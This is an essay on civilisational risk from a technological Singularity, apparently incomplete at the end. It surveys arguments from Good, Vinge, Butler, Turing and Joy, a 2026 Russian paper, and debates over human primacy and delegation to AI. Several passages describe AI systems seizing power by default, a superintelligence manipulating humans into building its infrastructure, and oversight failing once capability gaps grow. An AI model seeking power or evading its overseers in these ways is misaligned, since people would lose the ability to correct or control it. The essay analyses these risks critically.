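# Civilisational Risk from the Singularity: Loss of Human Primacy, Erosion of Subjectivity and Social Imbalance

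## What the Singularity is, and where the three arguments come from

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and then improves so fast that humans can no longer predict or steer events. Writers on the subject expect it to come with superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Most of the public argument is about whether humanity would survive the transition. A smaller body of writing, some of it older than the electronic computer, is about what would happen to the survivors. These writers fear that humans would lose their primacy to machines, that people would stop forming their own judgements, and that society would split between those who own or merge with the machines and everyone else.

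### The intelligence explosion

The core reasoning comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any engineer could, and that machine could design a still better one. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the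 machine early, so he did not mean the argument as a warning.

Whether self-improvement becomes an explosion depends on a number that this argument does not supply. Suppose that each improvement in a machine's ability to design machines leads, on average, to r further improvements of the same size. The first improvement then yields a total of 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on. If r is 0.5, the total approaches twice the first improvement and progress stops. If r is above 1, every round is bigger than the last, and growth continues until something else (physics, the supply of chips, the time that experiments take) pushes r back down. Much of the scepticism about the Singularity concerns r, because the easy improvements come first and earlier technologies have tended to follow an S-curve, with fast progress and then a plateau. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues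 (2017) asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences whether the explosion argument was broadly correct. Some 29 per cent thought it likely or quite likely, and 50 per cent unlikely or quite unlikely. They answered before the arrival of large language models, so the results are a poor guide to what they would say today.

The term "Singularity" caught on through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He borrowed the word from John von Neumann, who, as a colleague remembered, spoke of "some essential singularity" in human history beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, but Vinge considered the creation of superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity.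 He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that the change would be fast. Animals solve new problems about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would have roughly the same advantage over humans that humans have over other animals, and people would have to discard their existing models of the world. Vinge also doubted that anyone could prevent the Singularity, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He rejected Good's view of the ultraintelligent machine as a human tool, since humans are not the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

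By the 2010s "singularity" had so many meanings that some critics doubted it meant anything. Amnon Eden, in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, argued that all careful accounts share a core of superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Superintelligence here means minds so capable that measures such as IQ stop being informative. Acceleration means growth at a rising rate, though authors disagree about whether it is growth in intelligence, computation per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity is the turning point, which Eden compares to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing.

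Eden also distinguishes two scenarios that the word "Singularity" covers. In one, the superintelligence is a machine. In the other, it is a human enhanced by merging biology with technology, which the literature calls intelligence amplification. Writers mostly treat the machine scenario as a threat and the merger as a triumph, and Eden says that conflating the two has caused endless confusion in the debate. Vinge had allowed for both, listing computers and networks that "wake up", interfaces that bind users closely to their machines, and biological improvements to the brain.

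Discontinuity is the weakest part of this definition. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose objection Eden calls powerful, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to rank the coming step above earlier leaps in complexity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", while describing one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. In Eden's terms, that is acceleration without discontinuity, which on a strict reading is not a Singularity.

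This matters less for the three feared losses than it might seem. A writer who holds that nobody can foresee anything past the Singularity has little basis for listing its effects. But humans could lose first place, or the habit of judging for themselves, gradually as well as suddenly. The arguments are stronger as claims about very capable machines, however quickly they arrive, than as predictions about what lies beyond an unforeseeable break.

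### How far AI had come by late 2026

By late 2026 the companies that build AI were saying they could see parts of Good's loop in their own work. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published a joint statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the statement, the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and there is a real risk that capabilities will then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Both the report and the statement are companies' accounts of themselves, and both leave people inside the loop. Code is only one part of research, and "close to" implies that the rest still needs humans. Neither shows an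 r above 1 without people, so the feedback exists but does not yet sustain itself. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, nevertheless announced that superintelligence was "arriving" and that society should not accept a "handover" to AI (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

Wang was reacting to a claim made two days earlier by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The news site Common Dreams called the claim unverified. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* says that the work has passed several computer-based checks, and cites *Scientific American* as reporting that independent mathematicians think it is almost certainly valid. Wang inferred that machines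 will soon automate AI research, because it demands far less intellect than the Riemann Hypothesis. He thinks they still lack know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. He may be right about raw ability, but these gaps can keep r below 1, and he doesn't estimate how long they will take to close.

The word "handover" is more interesting than the forecast because people can hand over a society without anyone seizing it. Wang's stated alternative is a future in which "all humans have greater agency and empowerment", which goes well beyond survival. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, broadly agreed with Wang but pointed out that he gave no sign that Meta would slow down or that government should make it do so. Wang added the next day that the path was not inevitable, and cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model as proof of good faith.

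### Extinction, existential catastrophe and civilisational risk

Extinction, in which no humans remain, is the simplest harm in this field, but existential catastrophe is a broader category. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the idea of existential risk, uses it for two kinds of threat: that intelligent life from Earth will die out early, or that it will survive but lose for good most of its chance to develop in a desirable way. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even with ten billion people alive under it.

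Civilisational risk is the risk of lasting damage to the way humanity governs and understands itself, whether or not people die. Some of this damage would also be an existential catastrophe. Permanently losing human self-government would be one if self-government is a large part of what makes the human future worth having. But if two generations forgot how to reason without a machine and a third relearnt it, the damage would be serious without being existential. Vinge pointed to this kind of risk when he wrote that physical extinction "may not be the scariest possibility" and asked his readers to think of the different ways in which humans relate to animals.

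Copernicus and Darwin permanently changed how humanity understood itself, and few people would call either change a catastrophe. Anyone who claims that such a change is a civilisational harm therefore has to show that it would be bad for people beyond hurting their pride.

### Butler, Turing and Joy

Samuel Butler set out the first of the three arguments in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a half-mocking letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He treats machines as a new kingdom of life in which human use takes the place of natural selection. Watches, for example, descend from clocks and in his view may drive them extinct. He argues that people are building their own successors "in the supremacy of the earth" and will in time become the inferior race.

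Butler predicts that man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and will probably be better off domesticated than wild. The machines will treat people kindly because they need people to build new machines, fuel them and repair them. Butler recognises that this kindness may end once machines can reproduce on their own, and he remarks that it is in people's interest to help them do so. Machines that write most of a laboratory's code are a small step towards reproducing on their own.

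The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. If people reply that they cannot do without machines, Butler takes this as proof that servitude has begun and that we are "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". But people can depend on something without being ruled by it, as they depend on wheat. To rule people, machines would have to make decisions, which no machine did in 1863. Butler reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), through which it reached Alan Turing.

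Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, returned to the subject twice around 1951. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, he supposed that machines might come to think more intelligently than people do. Even if people stayed in control, for example by cutting the electricity when it mattered, he thought the species ought to feel "greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In this scenario humans are no longer the most intelligent but can still turn the machines off. Turing thus distinguished losing primacy from losing control, which many later authors conflate.

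Turing was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He argued that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. He gave a reason to expect that machines would become cleverer than people, but no reason why cleverness would bring them authority. He also expected resistance from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, which is the closest he came to a social question.

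Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, supplied the missing mechanism in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. He borrowed it from a long passage he had found in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which the essay reproduces. Joy learnt only when he turned the page that the passage's author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy called the crimes insane but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

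The passage considers two possibilities. Either people let intelligent machines make all their own decisions, or people keep control of the machines. In the first case, people drift into dependence on the machines, without anyone seizing power or deliberately giving it away. Machine decisions bring better results than human ones, so people accept more and more of them, and each acceptance is sensible on its own. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for humans to make. By then the machines are in effective control, because switching them off would amount to suicide. Later writers describe a related process as gradual disempowerment.

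In the second branch, the average person may control a car or a home computer, while a tiny elite controls the large systems. Because the elite no longer needs anyone's labour, the masses become superfluous. A ruthless elite might kill them. A kind one might keep everybody fed, healthy and occupied with hobbies, which would reduce them to the status of domestic animals, like the horse and dog in Butler's comparison but with other humans as their masters.

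The drift argument is stronger than the elite argument because it needs only machines that are usually right and people who notice, without malice or a sudden leap. The elite argument assumes its most important claim, that control over large systems must end up in few hands. Law, elections and public ownership have sometimes prevented that with earlier technologies. The only reason the passage gives for why they would fail here is that the masses would lose their bargaining power as workers, though that is a serious reason. Joy did not develop either argument very far. He mainly feared that individuals would misuse self-replicating technologies (engineered organisms, nanotechnology, robots), and he proposed giving up certain kinds of research.

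### The Russian paper of 2026

All three losses appear in *The Specifics and Risks of Technological Singularity in a Digital Society* (Agapova, Dyuzhikov and Plotnikova, 2026), an article by three philosophers and social scientists in Rostov-on-Don for the journal *Humanities of the South of Russia*. They first describe the Singularity as a situation in which humans are no longer the main subject of history and culture, because AI systems have begun to determine how civilisation develops. They then list its irreversible consequences.

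The first argument concerns the "cyborgisation" of human beings. As technology improves people's bodies and minds, society may become stratified in a way it never has before, with those who have undergone a high-tech "прошивка" (the Russian word for loading firmware onto a device) at the top. The second concerns superintelligence, which might come to see humans as rivals and compete with them for leadership. The third is the loss of человеческая субъектность, or human "subjectness". As machines make more decisions on people's behalf, they threaten human independence, which raises the question of whether any place for humans would remain. Agapova and colleagues later return to the loss of human primacy, reporting the view of mostly pessimistic researchers that an AI in charge of all technological processes would end it permanently. They contrast this view with the hope of a "friendly AI" with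 built-in ethical limits.

"Subjectivity" here translates the Russian субъектность and means being a subject, someone who forms their own judgements, acts on them and answers for them. It does not refer to conscious experience or bias. The Russian word comes from субъект, the one who acts, as opposed to the object, which is acted upon. Russian has a separate word, субъективность, for being personal or biased, but English uses "subjectivity" for both. "Agency" would be more natural and would work in many sentences, but English writers on AI now use it for software that acts on its own, and it does not quite cover forming a judgement or having a duty to answer for it. It also loses the contrast with "object", which the article relies on when, for example, it summarises Bostrom as warning that the human being may lose independence and become an object of AI's management. "Subjecthood" would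 be closer still, but hardly anybody uses it. The article's English reference list uses "Subjectivity" for the word, but in a title so badly translated that it is little evidence for that choice.

The article is weak evidence. It is a short philosophical essay with no original data, it relies on Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity in 2045, and it treats the event as most likely only a matter of time. It credits the philosopher John Searle with introducing the concept of "strong AI, or superintelligence", but Searle's term refers to the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, not to a computer that outperforms people. The article asks a question about the loss of subjectivity, its most distinctive claim, but does not give the argument that the claim needs.

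Agapova and colleagues also combine two kinds of Singularity that Eden distinguished. Their new social ranking comes from enhanced humans, while the loss of human primacy and of subjectivity comes from machines. Either could happen without the other. Vinge encountered the ranking problem in 1993, when a reader of his draft told him that amplifying the intelligence of individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He had hoped that enhancing humans would prove clearly safer than building machine minds, but was left unsure. An argument about social imbalance also has to cover a second route that Vinge described, which needs no implants. In this one, automation takes over higher and higher jobs, leaving truly productive work to a steadily smaller fraction of humanity.

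With those repairs, the claims come to one sentence each:

- Once machines surpass humans in ability, humans will lose first place in deciding what happens on Earth, and perhaps in authority and moral standing as well.
- As people leave more of their decisions to machines, they will cease to form their own judgements, act on them and answer for them.
- Superhuman machines will bring a large and lasting widening of the gaps in income, ownership, ability or political weight between those who own or merge with them and those who do not.

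Two other fears are much better known. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and humans have no clear way to regain it. Concentration of power means that a small group uses AI to gain power that others can no longer check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, likewise lists AI takeover and human takeover as separate challenges. People raised both fears within hours of Wang's post. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted by Common Dreams, worried about AI "becoming independent of human control", while the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that no superintelligence is coming and that the risk lies with the "technofascists". Neither fear covers the case Turing described, in which humans can still switch the machines off but are humbled as a species.

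## Human primacy, and the argument that machines would take it

In Turing's scenario, humans lose first place in intelligence but not in control. "Human primacy" covers at least four things, and an argument that humans will lose one of them doesn't show that they will lose the rest (or that the loss would be a harm, which is a further question):

- Ability: humans perform better than any other agent at the tasks they care about.
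- Deciding: human choices determine what happens more than any other agent's choices do.
- Recognised authority: law and custom treat humans as the ones entitled to decide.
- Moral standing: when interests conflict, human interests count for more than those of any other being.

In chess, humans have lost their primacy in ability but not in control or moral standing. The essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives the strongest chess program, Stockfish, an Elo rating of 3545, against 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. Under the usual Elo formula, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games, counting a draw as half a point. This is a rough figure because programs and people earn their ratings in separate pools. Stockfish's owner still decides when it plays and whether to follow its moves, and hardly anyone thinks the program has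 interests to consider.

A constitutional monarch holds formal authority but does not make the decisions. The British king appoints the prime minister and assents to every law, while ministers decide what the laws contain. This arrangement does not depend on his being less able than they are. Humans could end up in a similar position, keeping every title and signing every document while machines make the decisions. The reverse could also happen if a government named an AI system minister of procurement but civil servants still chose the contractors.

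Moral standing among humans doesn't depend on ability. A newborn baby can do very little, but its life counts for as much as a prime minister's. Yet people have often justified their standing over animals by their intelligence. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on legal personality, points out that moral and legal orders built on the uniqueness of human intelligence will need reinterpretation if that uniqueness ends. Someone who thinks a cow counts for less because it can't reason may have to accept that a machine that reasons better than he does counts for more than he does. He can appeal to the capacity to suffer instead, but that also strengthens the cow's claim, because cows can suffer.

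The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing better gives someone the right to rule. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this to any proposal to put an AI system in office, requiring its supporters to explain why superior capability gives the system authority and doesn't just make its advice useful. One possible explanation draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already had reason to do. Patients can accept a doctor's authority over doses without understanding pharmacology, provided they can see that the doctor's patients recover. People might come to recognise a machine's authority from its record in the same way. Rost adds that Raz limits this to cases where people can still judge the record for themselves.

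It also matters how much primacy humans lose. At parity, neither side leads, as when Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. Humans lose first place when machines pull ahead. In an inversion, machines direct humans, which never happened in chess. Small inversions happen at work, for example when software sends a warehouse worker from shelf to shelf, but a manager can change the software. An inversion of human affairs as a whole could happen only if no human could overrule the machines.

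### The gorilla problem

The usual argument that machines would take human primacy starts from the fate of the great apes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describes what he calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only where humans let them. Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. An opinion piece in Fair Observer cites a similar comparison by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who thinks that humans will be to AI what chickens are to humans.

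Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. Machines will become more intelligent than humans.
3. Competition moves decisions to whoever decides best.
4. So machines will come to direct human affairs.

People often leave out the third line or replace it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found six chains, from four speakers, in which a vastly more intelligent AI can predict and exploit humans, who therefore can't control it. Another fourteen chains, from twelve speakers, ended with a misaligned superintelligence eliminating humanity. The version with competition is less dramatic, but it doesn't require the machines to intend any harm.

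The first premise is doubtful if "intelligent" refers to individual brainpower. People with brains like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and for most of that time they were a fairly scarce large mammal. Their brains changed much less than the stock of knowledge they could learn from one another. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people knew how to live off the land. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha fed him. The essay *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* links dramatic social transformations to new means of passing on knowledge, such as spoken language, writing and print. On this view, people have power over gorillas because of inventions like rifles and title deeds, which no one could have invented alone.

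This weakens the premise, but it offers humans limited comfort. Language models learn from the same written record, take in far more of it than a person could ever read, and engineers can copy what one system has learnt to thousands of others. If culture made humans dominant, machines already have access to much of it. They don't automatically gain control of institutions, however. A system can learn property law and military history without owning property or commanding an army. Machines would have to take such positions, or people would have to give them away.

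Gorillas also had no say in how humans developed. They didn't design humans, own them or have any way to shut them down. Russell's comparison is a good warning against inattention, but it doesn't show what would happen to creators who pay attention to what they are building.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, a machine needs 7.5 months to double its intelligence, but by 17.9 months it is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and the curve heads for infinity as the eighteenth month ends. Thorstad thinks such claims are initially so implausible that only extraordinary evidence could support them, and he warns against extrapolating from steep growth curves. In a famous model from 1960, world population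 reaches infinity in 2026, whereas the actual population is now a little over eight billion.

His other objections are reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas become harder to find, as in a pond that nobody restocks. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it produced less than one. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because firms put in vastly more money and labour. Thorstad doesn't think AI researchers would escape this, because the easy discoveries run out whoever makes them.
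- A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster.
- Physics sets limits. The best circuits use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and they overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

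Thorstad also replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, Good's loop would not slow down. Chalmers points out that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance, although their design abilities differed relatively little. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

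The results of 2026 fit his point about bottlenecks fairly well. Suppose AI research consisted only of writing code, and Claude's 80 per cent share of Anthropic's merged code represented 80 per cent of the work. Even if Claude wrote its share instantly, research would go only five times faster, because people would still do the remaining fifth at their own speed. Real research includes much besides code, so the gain from coding alone is probably smaller. The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is harder to weigh. If it holds up, it shows that AI can contribute to very hard discoveries. But Thorstad claims that each further improvement takes more effort, and a single proof can't show whether effort is rising.

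A more basic problem with his argument from hardware is that whether progress counts as slow depends on the scale used to measure it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, among other things. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points a player gains multiplies the ratio of their expected score to a given opponent's by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in that ratio. A steady rise will also eventually pass the best human's rating, as it did in chess.

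The inversion argument can hold even if Thorstad is entirely right. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that they will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent. Competition can favour machines with a much smaller advantage, since a firm has reason to prefer a system that decides slightly better than its managers and costs a tenth as much. Slower growth would give people more time to respond, which could matter a great deal, but it wouldn't by itself preserve human primacy.

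Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reject the comparison between humans and machines. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. Human ability has always included tools, so better AI improves both sides of the comparison. In chess, a person with Stockfish can play as well as Stockfish, but only by following the moves it suggests instead of deciding for himself.

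### Intelligence is not yet power

Narayanan and Kapoor place AI alongside electricity, the car and the internet, as the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Their main objection is to the step from intelligence to power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning, and their proposal to talk about capability and power instead. A laboratory can quickly make a system more capable, but the system becomes powerful when somebody connects it to bank accounts, factories or government offices.

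In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They therefore don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* illustrates the general point with a chess game in which a superintelligence with only a king and pawns loses even to an unpractised human with a full set of pieces. Humans currently control most of the real-world equivalents of those pieces, including power stations, courts and armies, but they could lose that control.

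It is also unclear whether machines will decide better than people in every field. Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where computing power alone is enough to beat human players. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Forecasting contests can test this prediction. If it is correct, a foreign minister would gain little accuracy by deferring to a machine, although the machine might still be cheaper.

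A good decision-maker is reliable as well as accurate. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped write a paper on evaluating AI agents, suggest that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged. An adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time but errs unpredictably may be worse than one who is right 90 per cent of the time and knows when to ask for help.

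Human institutions often put a less able party in charge of one that clearly decides better. Voters who couldn't explain monetary policy elect the governments that appoint central bankers, and shareholders who have never run a company elect the boards that dismiss chief executives. Economists call the party that delegates the "principal" and the party that acts for it the "agent". In Rost's account of public bodies, delegation works because the principal can monitor the agent, assess its performance and revoke its powers. Shareholders use audited accounts and board elections for the same purposes.

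But this also depends on shared interests and law, which carry over to machines unevenly. A central banker buys groceries in the same currency as everyone else, and an executive with shares loses money when the company does. An AI system has no such stake unless its developers manage to train an equivalent into it. Experts and managers also have licences, savings and liberty to lose. *From Slaves to Synths?* notes that legal tools such as licensing, liability and sanctions rely on being enforceable. A court cannot imprison a program, though it can fine the company that sells it. Machines may at first be easier to dismiss than people, since a civil servant can appeal to a tribunal while a firm can cancel a software contract, but cancelling becomes harder once the firm depends on the software.

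Rost thinks that the whole arrangement fails when the gap in ability becomes radical, because the agent then understands the principal far better than the principal understands the agent. Theories of government have always presupposed what Rost calls "cognitive comparability", a rough parity of cognitive architecture between those who govern and those they govern. To see what happens without it, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role and applies six requirements:

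- legitimacy;
- accountability;
- corrigibility, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down;
- non-domination, meaning that people can effectively contest what it does;
- a limited scope;
- resilience under stress.

Four of the six show structural failures. Rost thinks institutional design could deal with limited scope and resilience. It could not help citizens who cannot follow their ruler's reasoning, or who face a permanent gap in ability that leaves them no effective way to contest its decisions. The checks would also weaken together. Today a regulator that misleads parliament may still lose in court, because judges can find things out independently. If the gap in ability were radical, parliament and court would depend on the same limited human capacity to understand what the machine was doing.

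This is a serious reply to anyone reassured by the example of voters and shareholders, but it applies most clearly to the extreme case. Oversight often takes much less ability than the work itself. A chip maker's shareholders can't design a chip, but they can read a profit figure. Voters rely on rival experts who are glad to expose each other's mistakes, and people might have AI systems check one another in the same way. Rost acknowledges that weaker supervisors can partially oversee stronger models. Judging by results works best when the results arrive soon and people agree on how to measure them, so it works much less well for a decision to go to war.

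### Seizure and delegation

Machines could come to direct humans by seizing control or by being given it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets out the usual case for seizure: an intelligent system need not care about human welfare, power is useful for many goals, and a system with superhuman abilities would probably succeed in getting it. This is the misaligned takeover described in the literature on loss of control, and it doesn't depend on competition between firms or on anyone's consent.

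Voluntary delegation is the drift into dependence described in the passage that Joy reproduced. Competition makes the drift harder to resist, since people who would rather make a decision themselves may lose out to competitors who delegate it to machines.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a 2026 book, suggests that AI would not need to enslave anyone. He imagines a superintelligence tricking humans into building power plants, server farms and chip factories, carrying monitors everywhere and giving it control of their weapons, and observes that humans already do all this. Stock himself doesn't believe in AI doomsday scenarios. Investors seeking profit would build the same server farms even if no machine had such aims, so the building is no evidence that machines are in charge. It does suggest that a machine with those aims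 would meet little resistance.

A hypothetical wholesaler of machine parts shows how delegation could turn into an inversion. It receives 500 requests for quotes a day, and its managers use an AI system to suggest prices.

1. At first the managers approve every quote. One in fifty contains a mistake that would cost £1,000, and the managers catch it, so their review saves an average of £20 a quote. The delay drives away some customers, at an average cost of £5 a quote. Review is worth the trouble.
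2. The system improves until only one quote in 500 contains such a mistake, and review now saves £2. Meanwhile a rival has begun to send its quotes within seconds, without approval, and impatient customers go there. Delay now costs £8 a quote. The firm stops approving individual quotes, and the managers set a minimum profit margin and check a weekly sample.
3. The managers still overrule the system occasionally. The finance director looks at the last hundred cases and finds that the firm would have earned more in seventy of them by leaving the price alone. She tells the managers to interfere less.
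4. The firm connects pricing to purchasing, stock and staffing, because the system does better when it handles them together. The right minimum margin now depends on forecasts that nobody else can make in time, so the managers ask the system what limits they should set for it.
5. Experienced managers retire. The firm doesn't replace them, and new recruits never learn to price a part unaided.
6. The directors discover that the system has been dropping small customers in remote areas, and they want it to stop. They can order a change, but they can't estimate the cost without the system or run the firm in its absence, and the rival is waiting for their customers.

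Every step is sensible given the previous ones. The directors have kept their authority throughout, although the system now makes most of the decisions. Whether this is an inversion depends on what would happen if the directors rejected the system's advice. They still direct the firm if they can accept a slightly lower profit to keep their remote customers, but the system effectively directs it if every departure from its advice would bankrupt them.

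The example also shows that competition does not always select "whoever decides best". Suppose one quote in a million contains a mistake that would cost £20 million, and a human reviewer would catch it. This adds an average of £20 to the value of reviewing each quote, so the firm should have kept reviewing them. But at 500 quotes a day and 250 working days a year, the mistake turns up about once in eight years. In most years the rival that skips review makes more money, and a careful firm may close before anyone learns that it was right.

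Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reasoning. They concede that when a human must approve every action, the human often approves without real scrutiny or the firm loses to a less safe competitor. They look to other forms of oversight instead, and they expect a growing share of human work to be controlling AI. They may still expect people to delegate a great deal to AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Narayanan to mean that AI would make most of the decisions now made by a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, and asks what role human brainpower would then have.

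Their confidence that people will stay in control depends partly on what people choose to do. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to their essay, quotes their view of AI as a tool that "we can and should remain in control of", and their guide describes their position as a prescription as much as a prediction. Law can protect companies that keep people in control from cheaper competitors that don't. Aviation rules require at least two pilots on large passenger aircraft, so no airline can undercut another by flying with one. A rule that every price quote above a certain value needs a human signature would protect the careful wholesaler in the same way. Such rules are harder to agree on and enforce between states, which is why Vinge doubted that any country could hold back for long.

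Even if every firm and ministry did as the wholesaler did, machines wouldn't necessarily rule. Thousands of systems with different owners and instructions would be competing, and the overall result might be one that no person or machine had chosen. Humans would have lost their primacy without any machine gaining it. For machines to gain it, they would have to coordinate, or a few of them would have to hold positions from which they could direct everyone else. Competition might produce such positions by driving most firms out of business, but the argument as it stands includes no reason why humans couldn't take them back.

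## Whether losing first place would be a harm in itself

Most people who worry about machines directing human affairs are worried about what the machines would do next. Gorillas are badly off because humans cut down their forests and hunt them, and a gorilla whose forest was safe would have no obvious reason to care which species came first. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* lists several risks under Russell's gorilla problem, including errors in carrying out a plan and badly designed goals, either of which could end in disaster. If engineers could rule out such failures, these risks would no longer be a reason to object to humans coming second.

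The instrumental claim is that second place is dangerous because whoever comes first may harm those below. The final claim, in the philosophical sense of "final", is that second place is bad in itself, even when it is perfectly safe. If only the instrumental claim is true, people would have no reason to stay in charge once machines were safe, but if the final claim is also true, everyone could lose something important even with a perfectly safe superintelligence.

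### The benevolent guardian

Testing the final claim requires a case without any danger. *On visions of a good future for humanity* describes a hypothetical superintelligence that out-thinks whole firms and societies, never sleeps or falls ill, and could take control of every key decision about civilisation and each person's fate. The benevolent guardian is a version of this superintelligence that also governs well by people's own standards. Nobody goes hungry, wars have ended, and people marry, work, worship and argue as they please. The guardian will never turn cruel or break down, but nobody can dismiss or overrule it.

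The example assumes that people under the guardian still think for themselves, since losing that ability would be a separate harm. When a town wants a bridge by the market square, the guardian listens to the arguments and may still build it three miles upstream, where floods won't wash it away. The townspeople can say they would have preferred the worse bridge, but they can't overrule the guardian.

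Under the guardian, humans have lost first place in ability and decision-making, but it is less clear that they have lost power overall. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks when AI systems' gain in power would lead to a human loss. A farmer whose children no longer catch malaria can do more with her life than before, but she can't join with her neighbours to change how the country is run. If she used to live under a dictator, she couldn't do that before either. If she was one of forty million voters, she has lost a very small say in how the country is run. So if her loss is serious, the reason can't just be that she gets less of what she wants.

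### A kind master is still a master

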